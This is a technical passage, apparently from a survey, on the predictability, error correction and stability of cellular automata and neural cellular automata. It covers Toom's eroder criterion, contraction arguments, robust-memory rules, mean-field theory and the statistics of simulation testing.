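Some rules allow much faster prediction. Under rule 90, a cell's state after T steps is the sum modulo 2 of certain starting cells, and Pascal's triangle shows which ones. Processors can add these in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. For a million steps, the sum includes only 128 starting cells, so the addition takes seven rounds.

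Rule 110 probably has no comparable shortcut. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting T steps of the rule is P-complete. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's size, and P-complete problems are the hardest of these to speed up with many processors. If many processors could predict rule 110 in a number of rounds bounded by a power of log T, as they can for rule 90, then every problem in P could be sped up in the same way. Most computer scientists expect that some can't be, but nobody has proved it.

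*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes too far when it concludes from rule 110's universality that computing a cell's state requires simulating every step "without shortcuts". That conclusion depends on the unproved assumption, and even with it, a method needing only √T rounds could exist. Universality alone also doesn't show that short runs are hard to predict. Cook's original simulation of Turing machines was exponentially slow, so it showed only that rule 110's unlimited future is undecidable. Neary and Woods needed a much faster simulation to show that short runs are hard to predict.

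Theyssier (2021), in *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata*, shows that a rule can be hard to predict over short runs or undecidable in the long run without being both. Under a freezing rule, each cell can only move down a fixed order of states, so it changes a limited number of times. For a single row of cells, predicting T steps of such a rule takes very little memory and is easy to speed up with many processors. Yet for some freezing rules it is undecidable whether a given cell will ever reach a given state. Theyssier also describes a rule with the opposite behaviour, in which a head sweeps back and forth across a finite zone, simulating one step of a P-complete rule on each full pass, while the zone shrinks by one cell at each turn. Short runs are P-complete to predict, but the long run is decidable because everything stops within a time proportional to the square of the zone's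 length.

Adding a dimension to a rule can remove the shortcut for predicting it. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) examines a freezing majority rule that is easy to predict in a single row, but P-complete to predict in a two-dimensional version that alternates between applying the rule horizontally and vertically. In *Life Without Death is P-complete*, Griffeath and Moore study a rule in which a cell comes alive if it has exactly three live neighbours and never dies. Growing patterns called "ladders" can turn or block each other, which is enough to build logic circuits. For this one rule, predicting a fixed number of steps is P-complete, deciding whether a finite pattern grows forever is at least as hard, and the long-run behaviour of patterns on a repeating background is undecidable.

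### Computational irreducibility

People often explain surprising behaviour by calling a rule computationally irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld call a rule irreducible if no algorithm can find the state after many steps, such as a million, faster than running every step. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most rules producing random-looking patterns or complex interacting structures are irreducible.

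The claim that typical rules are computationally irreducible is a conjecture, whereas the undecidability results are theorems about infinite classes of cases. Irreducibility is also less precise than P-completeness, because whether a rule is irreducible may depend on the computer and on how large a saving counts as faster. Israeli and Goldenfeld call rule 110 irreducible because it is universal, but Theyssier's freezing rules show that universality doesn't guarantee irreducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found that some irreducible rules are predictable on a larger scale. Failing to find a shortcut for a trained rule is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

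### What remains provable

These theorems rule out a single method that works for every rule or every start, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular rule is nilpotent or that a particular pattern lasts forever. For instance, there are only 256 elementary rules, so a finite list could record which of them are nilpotent once someone had worked out each case. No finite list could cover every start for rule 110, because there are infinitely many.

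Restricting the class of rules can also make a question decidable. *Effective Projections on Group Shifts to Decide Properties of Group Cellular Automata* (2023) considers rules that respect an algebraic operation on the states, as rule 90 respects addition modulo 2. For these rules, nilpotency, surjectivity and many other properties are decidable in any number of dimensions. The algorithms from the proofs are impractical, but for rules based on ordinary addition, earlier work often provides easy checks on the local rule. Similarly, whether a rule removes every finite island of errors is undecidable in general but decidable for monotone binary rules, under which changing inputs from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0.

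Nobody has shown that a typical picture-growing NCA is universal, and training it to return to one picture may make universality less likely. But rule 110 is universal even though nobody designed it to compute, so a rule that is small or appears to behave simply could still be universal. Moving signals that can cross, block or redirect each other are a sign that a rule may be universal, especially if other structures can store information.

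The wording of a question is another clue. Words such as "ever", "always" and "any grid" often remove the limits that make a question decidable. A question is also suspect if a run could confirm one answer but never the other. Restoring the limits can make such a question manageable. For example, "Will the lizard recover from any damage?" sets no limit on the damage, the grid or the time. For the lizard circuit, one could ask instead whether the outline returns within 50 steps on a 20×20 grid after any one cell has lost all its bits. A computer can answer that by running all 400 cases.

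## Proving collective behaviour from properties of the rule

For some classes of rule, a short calculation on the local rule determines what happens on a grid of any size at all future times. The best-known case concerns error correction. Suppose every cell should be 1, but some have wrongly become 0. In 1980 Andrei Toom showed how to tell, for monotone binary rules, whether the rule always repairs such errors and whether it can keep up when new ones keep arriving. *Peierls bounds from Toom contours* (Swart, Szabó and Toninelli, 2026) simplifies Toom's proof, and *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023) surveys related work.

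### Which rules erode errors

Majority votes are monotone because changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Life isn't monotone, because a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive but one with four stays dead. Only 20 of the 256 elementary rules are monotone. One can test a rule table by changing each entry's inputs from 0 to 1 one at a time and checking that the output never drops. A SAT solver can check this property for a circuit.

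A one-set is a set of cells in the neighbourhood such that the output is 1 whenever they are all 1, whatever the other cells hold. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is a one-set. The minimal one-sets describe a monotone rule completely, since a cell becomes 1 exactly when all the cells in at least one of them are 1.

An eroder is a rule that turns every configuration with finitely many zeros into all ones after some number of steps. To test whether a monotone rule is an eroder, we place the cell at (0, 0) with its neighbours around it and draw the convex hull of each minimal one-set. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains the set's points. For two points, it is the line segment between them. The rule is an eroder exactly when no point lies in all the hulls.

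In north-east-centre voting, each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Any two of these three cells form a minimal one-set, so the hulls are the three sides of a triangle. No point lies on all three sides, so the rule is an eroder.

We can also see why the errors disappear by drawing a right-angled triangle around them, with its legs running north and east from the lower left corner. A cell just left of the triangle has only its eastern neighbour inside, and a cell just below the triangle has only its northern neighbour inside, so neither can become 0. A cell on the sloping side has its northern and eastern neighbours outside, so it becomes 1. The sloping side therefore moves inwards by one diagonal per step while the other two sides stay where they are. A 10×10 block of errors spans 19 diagonals, so it is gone within 19 steps.

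Now let each cell take the majority among itself and all four of its nearest neighbours. The minimal one-sets are the ten ways of choosing three of these five cells. A choice that leaves out the centre must include two opposite neighbours, and the segment between them passes through the centre. The centre therefore lies in every hull, so the rule is not an eroder. A 2×2 block of zeros survives because each of its cells has two neighbours in the block, and the three zeros form a majority. The block doesn't grow, because each cell bordering it has only one neighbour in it.

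The shared point need not be a cell. In an example from Gács, with 0 and 1 swapped, a cell becomes 1 if both cells on at least one diagonal of a 2×2 block are 1, where the block has the cell as its lower left corner. The diagonals have no cell in common, but they cross at (½, ½), so the rule is not an eroder. A 2×2 block of zeros turns into a plus sign of five zeros, then back into a 2×2 block one cell further down and to the left, and this repeats forever. The zeros move by (−½, −½) per step on average, which is the negative of the shared point.

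### Why eroders withstand noise

Removing one island of errors is easier than correcting errors that never stop. Suppose that at every step each cell, independently and with probability p, becomes 0 instead of following the rule. If every cell starts at 1, the share of ones settles at a long-run value. The rule is stable if this value approaches 1 as p approaches 0. By Toom's theorem, a monotone rule whose output is not constant is stable if it is an eroder. If it is not an eroder, the long-run share of ones is 0 for every p above 0.

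Gács and Törmä (2018), in *Stable Multi-Level Monotonic Eroders*, give a short proof of the negative half. If a rule is not an eroder, some island of zeros lasts for ever. Noise has a small but fixed chance of creating that island at any given place and time. Further errors can't remove it, because under a monotone rule extra zeros never produce extra ones. For any given cell, an island that reaches it will eventually form.

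This may take so long that a simulation gives a misleading result. Under five-cell voting with p = 0.01, noise hits all four cells of a given 2×2 block at once in one step out of 100 million. A 64×64 grid whose edges wrap round has 4,096 such blocks, so the first permanent one appears after about 24,000 steps on average. In a test of 3,000 steps, the grid would probably appear to repair itself well.

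The positive half is harder to prove. If a cell is 0 under north-east-centre voting and noise did not hit it at that step, each of the three one-sets must have contained a 0 one step earlier, or the cell would now be 1. We can therefore trace three paths back through time.

1. The path through zeros in the set {centre, north} never changes column.
2. The path through zeros in {centre, east} never changes row.
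3. The path through zeros in {north, east} moves one cell north or east at every step.

One fault cannot cause a later error by itself. If all three paths led back to a single fault m steps earlier, that fault would have to be in the same column and row as the cell and also m moves away from it, which is possible only if m is 0. A longer history needs several faults, with new sets of three paths starting in between. Swart and colleagues call such a network a Toom contour. They show that, for this rule, a contour with k faults has at most 3(k − 1) steps on paths of each kind.

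The rest is counting. There are at most n·3⁷ⁿ contours with n steps of each kind, for n of at least 1, and noise produces a given set of k faults with probability pᵏ. Since k is at least 1 + n/3, the chance that a cell is 0 is at most

p · [1 + Σ n·(3⁷p^(1/3))ⁿ], summing over n = 1, 2, 3, …

The sum is finite if p is below 3⁻²¹, about one in ten billion, and the whole expression shrinks to 0 along with p.

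This proved noise level is tiny because the proof uses a loose count. A companion paper, *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours* (Swart, Szabó and Toninelli, 2025), raises it to 1/12,000 with a more careful count. In simulations, ones survive up to a noise level of about 0.053. The table also includes the cooperative rule, under which a cell becomes 1 if it was already 1 or if its northern and eastern neighbours were both 1.

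| Rule | Minimal one-sets | Point in every hull | Proved to keep some ones below | Simulated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-east-centre voting | any two of centre, north, east | none | 1/12,000 | 0.053 |
| Cooperative rule | {centre}; {north, east} | none | 1/64 | 0.105 |
| Five-cell voting | any three of five cells | (0, 0) | never | 0 |
| Diagonal rule | the two diagonals of a square | (½, ½) | never | 0 |

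The theorem therefore establishes that an eroder copes with sufficiently rare errors, but the usable noise level still has to come from simulation.

The noise doesn't have to be independent. Gács notes that it is enough if, for some small ε, the chance that any k chosen cell-and-time pairs are all faulty is at most εᵏ. Whether the errors favour one state matters more. Five-cell voting fails when noise favours zeros, but simulations suggest, though nobody has proved, that it works when noise produces zeros and ones equally often.

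The theorem also assumes an infinite grid. On a finite one, noise eventually erases everything, although Gács reports that for finite versions of Toom's stable automata, the time this takes grows exponentially with the grid's size. If the edges wrap round, north-east-centre voting can't repair a full column of zeros, because every cell in it agrees with its northern neighbour. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a column is not an island on an infinite grid.

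### Remembering more than a uniform background

To store a bit, a grid must repair both stray zeros among ones and stray ones among zeros. North-east-centre voting does both because a majority vote treats the two values alike. The cooperative rule does not do both, because a stray 1 in a field of zeros stays there forever.

In a single row of cells, no monotone rule can erase both every finite island of zeros and every finite island of ones. If a rule erases every finite island of zeros, then by Toom's criterion the hulls of its one-sets share no point, so two of those hulls must be disjoint intervals. Any set of cells that can force the output to 0 must share a cell with each of the two corresponding one-sets, since otherwise some input would force the output to be both 0 and 1. The hull of any such set therefore covers the gap between the two intervals. Because all these hulls share the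 gap, Toom's criterion with 0 and 1 swapped implies that the rule fails to erase some finite islands of ones.

A rule that repairs a uniform background can also help protect a picture or a computation, if the information is stored in many copies. In 1988 Gács and John Reif built a three-dimensional automaton that runs any one-dimensional automaton despite noise. It replaces each original cell with a whole plane of cells that should all hold the same state. At every step it first applies north-east-centre voting within each plane, then the original rule across the planes. For a computation on S cells lasting T steps, the number of copies of each cell only has to grow like the square of log(ST). The proof is essentially that of Toom's theorem, because each plane should be uniform.

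### Where Toom's criterion stops working

Without monotonicity, extra errors can cancel each other or set off new behaviour, so the tracing argument fails. No general algorithm can then decide whether a rule is an eroder, even for a single row of cells with two states.

Some questions about monotone rules are also undecidable. Gács describes a one-dimensional monotone binary rule for which no algorithm can tell, given an island, whether the rule will erase it. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary rule of this kind erases an island of just two cells, either. These results are compatible with Toom's criterion, which determines whether a rule erases *all* islands. If some survive, the criterion doesn't identify all of them.

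With three or more states, erosion no longer guarantees stability. Gács and Törmä give an example on a single row with states 0, 1 and 2, where 0 is the correct state. Without noise, an island of N twos first turns into ones from the right, one cell per step, and the ones then turn into zeros from the left, so the island is gone after 2N steps. Now suppose noise occasionally creates a 2. Each time this happens just outside the left end, the island grows by a cell, and that end cannot shrink while it holds a 2. A 1 can reach it only by crossing the entire island without meeting a new error, which becomes exponentially less likely as the island grows. A large enough island is therefore very likely to last for ever. Gács and Törmä found a condition, checkable by an algorithm, that identifies exactly which monotone rules on a single row are stable, for any number of ordered states. The problem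 is open for grids of more dimensions.

Updating cells at random times causes problems even with two states. Swart and colleagues report convincing arguments by the mathematician Lawrence Gray that letting cells skip updates can make a stable eroder unstable and can also stabilise a rule that is not an eroder. They prove stability for some automata that choose among several rules at random, although a random choice among eroders is not always stable. Their proof requires the edges of an island to close in on it overall even if the slowest available rule acts on each edge. Skipping an update moves no edge, so the proof does not cover random masking. The companion paper extends the method to more kinds of random rule, but also constructs one for which the sum over contours is infinite at every noise level, although the rule is probably stable. However, Gray proved that north-east-centre voting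 still retains information about its starting state under small noise when cells update at random times.

Few trained rules meet all these conditions. The hand-built checkerboard circuit isn't monotone because it contains NOT gates, and a growing NCA has real-valued states. To use the theorem, one can train a circuit with one bit per cell and only AND and OR gates. Any such circuit is monotone, and its one-sets determine whether it is an eroder.

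### Contraction

For real-valued states, the simplest certificate is that the local rule always shrinks differences. This means there is a number L below 1 such that, whenever two neighbourhoods differ by at most d in every cell, the rule's outputs differ by at most L·d. For example, a rule that sets each cell to 0.9 times the average of its neighbourhood has L = 0.9.

1. Take two configurations and let d be the largest difference between them in any cell. No neighbourhood differs by more than d, so after one update no cell differs by more than L·d.
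2. Repeating this T times leaves a difference of at most Lᵀ·d. For L = 0.9, it falls below a thousandth of its starting size after 66 steps.

The condition does not depend on the number of cells, so checking it on one neighbourhood covers grids of every size. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents Banach's contraction principle, by which a contraction has exactly one resting state and approaches it from every starting state.

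But this guarantee also means that a contracting rule removes every initial pattern on a grid without edges. Every cell on such a grid runs the same rule in the same surroundings, so shifting a resting state by one cell in any direction gives another resting state. Since there is only one resting state, the shifted and original states must be identical, which means all cells hold the same value.

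A growing NCA that keeps its lizard can't have L below 1 for all configurations, and we can show this without any measurement. An empty grid stays empty, so if the rule were a contraction, every lizard would fade away.

On a grid with edges, the resting state can vary from cell to cell, mostly near the edges. If cells read only their immediate neighbours, comparing the resting state with a copy of itself moved by one cell shows that the difference between adjacent cells is multiplied by at most L with each cell further from the edge. For L = 0.9, less than a tenth of the difference remains 22 cells in. Such a rule could produce a border but could not fill a large grid with stripes of constant strength.

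Cells that read a fixed image at every step have different surroundings, so their resting state can vary from place to place. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) uses this in networks that repeatedly apply the same convolutions (local filters) to a working memory and a fixed input. Each filter is scaled to stretch its input by at most a chosen factor below 1, which keeps L below 1. The result then depends on the input and not on the memory's initial contents. An NCA that classifies an image could gain the same guarantee, but it would lose the ability to retain any information except the image. The paper reports that staying close to the limit of 1 seems to help with hard problems, which suggests that strong contraction hinders computation.

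According to *Accelerating Dynamical System Simulations with Contracting and Physics-Projected Neural-Newton Solvers* (2021), a ReLU network that receives its own output as its next input contracts if the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix is below 1, so that every matrix shrinks the vectors it acts on. This test is easy, but it can't succeed on a growing NCA, even near a finished picture, because the NCA adds the network's output to the old state. If the network has Lipschitz constant K, the layer-by-layer estimate of the update's Lipschitz constant is 1 + K, which is never below 1.

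### An exact test for random updates

Randomly skipped updates also prevent contraction in a single step, but for linear rules one can calculate whether differences die out on average. *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (Zuo, Shi and Liu, 2026) derives the exact condition for this on a grid with one number per cell and edges that wrap round, and tests it on diffusion. Each cell updates with probability α, and an updating cell adds to its value c times the sum of its four neighbours' values minus 4c times its own.

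One can split any configuration into waves. If all cells update, each wave is multiplied by 1 − b, where b runs from 0 for the uniform pattern to 8c for a checkerboard. With random updates the average factor is 1 − αb, but the randomness also creates new irregularities. For diffusion, the condition of Zuo and colleagues simplifies to two requirements: αb must be below 2 for every wave, and the average over all waves of

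(1 − α)b / (2 − αb)

must be below 1. Everything except the uniform part then dies out in mean square, meaning that the average of its squared size goes to 0.

With c = 0.4 and all cells updating, the checkerboard is multiplied by −2.2 at every step and grows without bound. If each cell updates half the time, the average above is about 0.92 and the grid settles. At c = 0.45 that average is about 1.35, so the irregularities grow. Replacing the random mask by its average would wrongly predict that they shrink, because every average factor still lies between −1 and 1. In simulations of 27 settings, Zuo and colleagues found four such mistakes, while their condition was right in all 25 cases that were not exactly on the boundary. The condition doesn't apply to a trained NCA, because its network and alive masks are not linear.

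### Certificates for trained automata

No published work seems to prove that a trained growing NCA will keep its picture. *Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) speculates, using a Lipschitz argument, that combining several update functions makes automata more robust because no single function can cause a large jump alone.

Proofs for other trained systems suggest a less demanding goal. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes systems steered by a neural network. For these, a verification program proved contraction across nearly all of a region that the system never leaves. The proof's measure of distance can vary from state to state, so a map that stretches ordinary distances may still count as contracting. The uniformity argument would not apply to a region around one finished lizard, because a lizard moved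 sideways lies outside that region.

Even there, contraction may not hold. Kvalsund and Stovold (2026), in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, trained three lizard-growing NCAs with synchronous updating and followed them for thousands of steps. None came to rest. One settled into a regular cycle and the other two into more complicated oscillations, all too small to change the lizard image. Two different points on a cycle never converge, so a certificate that requires a single resting state cannot hold on a region containing the cycle.

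Kvalsund and Stovold also estimated Lyapunov exponents, the long-run exponential rates at which tiny differences grow or shrink. The largest were 0, −0.005 and −0.009, so they found no sign of chaos. These are numerical estimates along particular runs, and they don't measure how the system responds to large disturbances. After large circular wounds, all the lizards returned to the right picture, but some of the hidden states ended up in a second oscillation pattern, separate from the original.

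A user therefore needs a proof that the state stays near the picture, whether or not it comes to rest. One could choose a tolerance for each channel of each cell and check that, if every cell starts within its tolerances, every cell is still within them after an update. Because the rule is local, each check involves only the 400 numbers in a 5×5 block, instead of all 82,944 on a 72×72 grid. A cell that skips its update stays within its tolerances, so the proof would also cover random updating if the alive masks were handled carefully.

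Measurements by Zuo and colleagues show why this is unlikely to work with small tolerances. They trained 30 growing NCAs from the seed alone, from a pool of earlier results, or from a pool with damage. At step 96 they calculated how one full update, with the alive masks held fixed, would transform tiny disturbances. The largest eigenvalue of this transformation was above one in all 30 models, so if it were repeated, some disturbance would keep growing until it exceeded any set of small tolerances around that state.

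Yet all 20 models trained with a pool still held their picture after 4,096 steps, while eight of the ten trained from the seed alone had lost it. The one-step calculation produced the same warning for both groups. In a real run the state keeps changing, so the next update may shrink what the last one stretched. A useful certificate would have to cover many updates at once, or allow tolerances large enough for the network's nonlinearity to pull the state back.

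## Testing by simulation where proof runs out

When no certificate covers a rule, we have to run it many times and decide how far to trust the results. In 2025 Ehsan Pajouheshgar, Aditya Bhardwaj, Nathaniel Selub and Ethan Lake created a good test case by training automata to remember one bit despite noise, then converting every trained network into a complete rule table. So the local rules are fully known, but how they behave on a large grid over a long time is an open question.

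### Training a memory

The grid stores the bit as its majority value, so a grid of mostly ones means 1. Each cell holds a single number. A network with 128 hidden units reads the nine numbers in the 3×3 block around a cell and outputs that cell's next value. Training used 64×64 grids with large patches of wrong cells, synchronous updates, and rollouts of at most eight steps. At every step, noise hit each cell with a probability p of up to 5%. A cell hit by noise becomes 1 with probability (1 + η)/2 and 0 otherwise. The bias η ranges from −1, where noise produces only zeros, to 1, where it produces only ones.

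After training, the researchers gave each network all 512 blocks of zeros and ones and rounded its outputs to make a table. Training had used continuous values, so the rounded table is a new rule and needs its own tests. Of 1,000 networks trained from different random seeds, 37 gave tables that worked as robust memories. In a robust memory, the grid keeps its bit for a time that grows without limit as the grid gets larger, even under weak noise with some bias.

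### What the tables settle

The researchers also proved a theorem about rules in which each cell takes the majority value of an odd number of cells in its 3×3 block. Under synchronous updating, such a rule is a robust memory exactly when no half-turn maps the voting region onto itself. North-east-centre voting meets this condition because its three cells form a corner. Voting among a cell and its four nearest neighbours does not, because those five cells form a plus sign, which looks the same after a half-turn.

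One half of the proof concerns a straight boundary between zeros and ones. If we turn the grid by 180 degrees and swap the two values, the boundary looks the same, but any motion is reversed. A majority vote treats the two values alike, so if the voting region is also unchanged by the turn, the boundary cannot move, and large islands with gently curved edges survive.

Toom's criterion, which compares the convex hulls of the one-sets, leads to the same result and shows why the size of the block matters.

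1. Every smallest possible majority of the voting cells is a minimal one-set. The rule is not an eroder exactly when some point c lies in the hull of every such majority.
2. This means that no line through c has a majority of the voting cells strictly on one side. So c must itself be a voting cell, and any line through c that misses the others must leave equal numbers on its two sides.
3. Now rotate the line about c. Whenever a voting cell crosses from one side to the other, another must cross back at the same moment, so the voting cells lie in opposite directions from c, in pairs.
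4. In a 3×3 block, two cells in opposite directions from c are also equally far from it. The region therefore has half-turn symmetry.

Step 4 fails in larger blocks. The researchers give the example of a region with cells at (0, 0), (1, −1), (−2, 2), (−1, −1) and (2, 2). No half-turn maps this region onto itself, but its outer cells lie in opposite directions from the centre, and the rule cannot erase square islands more than ten cells wide. A 3×3 block has 256 possible regions with an odd number of cells, and 28 of them have half-turn symmetry. The theorem therefore certifies the other 228 without a simulation.

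The theorem doesn't cover trained rules that aren't majority votes. If the table of such a rule is monotone, one can apply Toom's criterion directly, once to the table as it stands and once with 0 and 1 swapped. A rule that passes both times is a robust memory under synchronous updating. But the researchers also found memories that don't meet these conditions. For those, the evidence that they remember comes from simulation, even though anyone can read all 512 rows of their tables.

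The study examines four rules, A to D, most closely:

| Rule | How it behaves |
|---|---|
| A | Takes a majority vote among five cells and erodes islands into pentagons |
| B | Erodes islands into moving triangles |
| C | Squeezes islands along a slanting axis |
| D | Has exponentially many resting patterns without noise, but keeps its bit when there is some |

Rule D works as a memory only when there is noise. Without noise, the grid can get stuck in any of its resting patterns, and a little noise presumably frees it so correction can continue. Toom's criterion could not have certified this behaviour, because any rule that passes it also corrects errors without noise. Someone testing D would probably start with a noiseless run, see it fail and wrongly reject the rule.

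### Mean-field prediction

Mean-field theory is the standard shortcut from a local rule to the behaviour of the collective. It ignores the positions of the cells and assumes that each one is 1 independently, with the same probability q. Let g(q) be the probability that the rule then outputs 1. After one noisy update, the share of ones is

(1 − p)·g(q) + p(1 + η)/2.

The theory predicts a memory if repeating this calculation can settle at either of two values of q, one for mostly zeros and one for mostly ones.

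For a majority vote among three cells, g(q) = 3q² − 2q³. With unbiased noise, q = ½ is always a fixed point. The grid can keep a majority only if small departures from ½ grow, which requires (1 − p)·g′(½) > 1. Since g′(½) = 3/2, the predicted threshold is p = 1/3. *Squeezing codes* (Lake and Ro, 2025) puts the true threshold for north-east-centre voting at around 14%.

For five voters, the slope is 15/8 and the predicted threshold is 47%. The prediction is the same for rule A and for voting among a cell and its four nearest neighbours, because the theory leaves out how the voters are arranged. Because of that difference in arrangement, A is a robust memory, while the other rule loses its bit under biased noise, however weak.

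Pajouheshgar and colleagues report that mean-field theory also makes the opposite error, missing the memories of rules such as B and C. Their published formulas don't support this. B's table leaves a grid of zeros unchanged, so g(0) must be 0, but the formula for B gives g(0) = 1 because its sign is reversed. The formulas for C and D have the same error. With the sign corrected, the slope for B is 75/32, and the theory predicts a memory up to about 57% noise. It also predicts memories for C and D at low noise, including for D at zero noise, where the real rule fails.

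Lake and a new co-author, Sunghan Ro, later found rules for which mean-field theory does predict no memory. Their rule R has two kinds of update. An OR update sets a cell to 1 if it or its left or right neighbour is 1. An AND update leaves a cell at 1 only if it and its upper and lower neighbours are all 1. An island of ones therefore widens while losing its top and bottom rows, until it vanishes. Islands of zeros grow taller and narrower until they vanish too.

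Suppose each update is OR or AND with equal probability. Mean-field theory then gives

g(q) = ½[q³ + 1 − (1 − q)³].

If 90% of the cells are ones, the share falls to 86.4% at the next step and keeps falling towards one half, even without noise. Lake and Ro have two other rules, F and M, whose updates compare only two cells. For these, g(q) is ½[q² + 1 − (1 − q)²], which simplifies to q. The equation therefore includes no error correction, and any noise should erase the bit.

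In simulations with cells updating at random times, all three rules retain memory. Their thresholds for unbiased noise are about 2.5% for R, 1.1% for F and 0.3% for M. The theory's predictions are wrong because neighbouring cells are not independent. Ones form solid islands, and correction happens along their edges, where a cell's horizontal neighbours may differ from its vertical ones.

Lake and Ro then added correlations between nearby cells to the equations, and the memory returned. The improved theory predicts a threshold of about 3% for R. It also predicts that R has no memory in four dimensions, which simulations confirmed. For a version of R that leaves out the cell's own state, it predicts a threshold of 1/17, or 5.9%, while simulations give 3.8%. These estimates are useful, but the simpler theory had looked just as reasonable before anyone simulated the rules.

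### Changing the timing

All 1,000 networks were trained with synchronous updating, which Toom's theorem also assumes. But update timing alone can determine whether a rule retains memory. For R, the threshold is about 15% when every cell updates at once, with OR and AND steps alternating, but only about 3% when cells update at random times.

Lake and Ro's rule T alternates OR and AND over a cell, its right neighbour and its lower neighbour. Each cell updates with probability α at every step. Without noise, T repairs an island of errors if α is above about 0.385. Below that, the island turns into a patch of disorder that spreads across the grid, and T loses its memory altogether. T would therefore pass a repair test at 0.5, the usual setting for a growing NCA, but fail one at 0.3.

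Another example from the 2025 study shifts the three cells of north-east-centre voting one place down and to the left. With synchronous updating, the shift only makes the whole pattern drift across the grid, but when cells update at random times, the rule no longer erodes islands fast enough to withstand biased noise.

Random timing can also help. Pajouheshgar and colleagues modified some rules so that uniform grids were no longer stable, and some of these rules remember only under asynchronous updating. To see how this can happen, suppose we edit a table so that a cell in a block of nine zeros becomes 1 and a cell in a block of nine ones becomes 0. If all cells update at once, every cell in a uniform grid flips at every step. If one cell updates at a time, only that cell flips. Its neighbours' blocks are then no longer uniform, so the unedited rows apply and may correct the error.

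The 2025 study had no simple condition that would guarantee a memory under asynchronous updating. Chakraborty and Lee (2026), in *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization*, proved a sufficient condition for monotone rules and used it to show that R is stable. In R, a row of errors next to a long clean row reliably dies out, though at random times, so the clean region advances row by row. The proof allows OR and AND updates to happen at different rates, as long as neither is more than about 1.65 times as frequent as the other. Applying the condition to a new rule still requires a separate estimate of how reliably large blocks get cleaned. As with Toom's theorem, the usable noise level has to be found by simulation.

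### Designing the test

These examples suggest that a test of a memory should vary the noise level and the timing. It should also try noise biased toward ones and, separately, toward zeros, because a rule may protect one value better than the other. For R, F and M, noise that produces only one value roughly halves the threshold. This is about as expected, since half of all unbiased noise events agree with the stored bit and do no harm.

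Simulations can be misleading when the bias is very weak. In the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, a magnetic field h favours one of the two values much as biased noise does. Chakraborty and Lee note that at low temperature the disfavoured value lasts for a time of about e^(C/h), where C is a constant. Halving the field squares this time. A simulation with a small h may therefore show no losses even though the bit is certain to disappear, and a larger grid doesn't prevent the loss.

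A test should also include different starting grids. Lake and Ro ran their rules without noise from random 200×200 grids, 1,000 times each. R always settled quickly on all zeros or all ones. F and M sometimes formed bands of the minority value that travelled round the grid for a very long time. Tests that begin only with clean grids would miss these bands.

Starting with a large island of wrong cells also helps, because waiting for noise to create one can take too long. The time to erase the island should grow in proportion to its radius, as it did for R, F and M. In the low-temperature Ising model it grows with the square of the radius, so larger islands shrink more slowly. Biased noise pushes an island's edge outward at a steady speed, so islands above some size grow instead of shrinking.

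The edges of the grid also matter. North-east-centre voting keeps its exponentially long memory if the edges wrap round. Without wrapping, the cell in the north-east corner has no northern or eastern neighbour to correct it. Once noise that produces only ones hits that cell, it stays at 1 forever and the error spreads, so the stored bit lasts only for a time proportional to the grid's width. R, F and M have no corner with this weakness.

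One also has to define failure before running the simulations. Lake and Ro start from a uniform grid and record how long it takes for the share of correct cells to fall below 75%. They call the average over many runs the memory time. For a picture-growing automaton, one could set a maximum error in the visible channels and record when the picture first exceeds it.

### Extrapolating from small grids

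Below the threshold, the memory time of a good rule soon becomes too long to simulate. One can measure it on small grids and extrapolate. On an L×L grid whose edges wrap round, R loses its bit when wrong cells form a strip all the way round. This takes a number of faults proportional to L, and each has a probability proportional to p. The chance of failure per step should therefore behave like

(p/p_c)^(kL),

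where p_c is the threshold and k is a constant of the rule. The memory time grows like the inverse of this, apart from a factor that depends on p but not on L.

For example, suppose the noise is at half the threshold and the bit lasts for 10,000 steps on average on a 30×30 grid. On a 45×45 grid it lasts for 320,000 steps.

1. The time has grown by a factor of 32, or 2⁵, over 15 extra cells of width. So 15k = 5 and k = 1/3, which is about the value Lake and Ro found for R with unbiased noise.
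2. A 90×90 grid is 60 cells wider than the first one, so the formula predicts a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.
3. The predicted memory time is therefore about 10 billion steps.

Two sizes are enough to calculate k but not to test the formula. *Local decoders for fault-tolerant quantum computation and translation-invariant stabilizer codes* (Selub, Bhardwaj and Lake, 2026) proves failure bounds for hand-designed automata that protect quantum memories. Errors in these memories leave detectable defects, and the automaton moves the defects in each cluster towards one corner until they cancel. The bound has the form (p/p₀)^(L^a), where p₀ is a threshold and a is positive and may be below 1.

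If the exponent in our example grew with the square root of L, the same two measurements would give an estimate of about 800 million steps for the 90×90 grid, less than a tenth of the first estimate. Measuring a 60×60 grid would help us choose between the two formulas, which predict about 10 million and 6 million steps at that size. Although they had a proof, Selub and colleagues also used simulation to estimate how much noise their automaton tolerates. For the surface code, a common design for quantum memories, they estimated a threshold of about 1.1%.

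The value of k also determines how large the test grids must be. For M, k is about 1/20, so at half the threshold, widening the grid by 100 cells multiplies the memory time by only 32. On a few small grids, M could easily look like a rule whose memory time doesn't depend on size. For a rule that cannot erase large islands, the memory time may fall as the grid grows, because a larger grid has more places where a fatal island can form. So the change in memory time with grid size is better evidence than a long memory time on one grid.

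Extrapolation also assumes that larger grids fail in the same way as small ones. If a rare island can survive only when it is wider than any of the test grids, no measurement on those grids will reveal it.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose we run a rule 1,000 times and it never fails. If its true chance of failure per run is f, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when f is about 0.003. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rule fails in at most about 0.3% of runs. For n runs without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million such runs.

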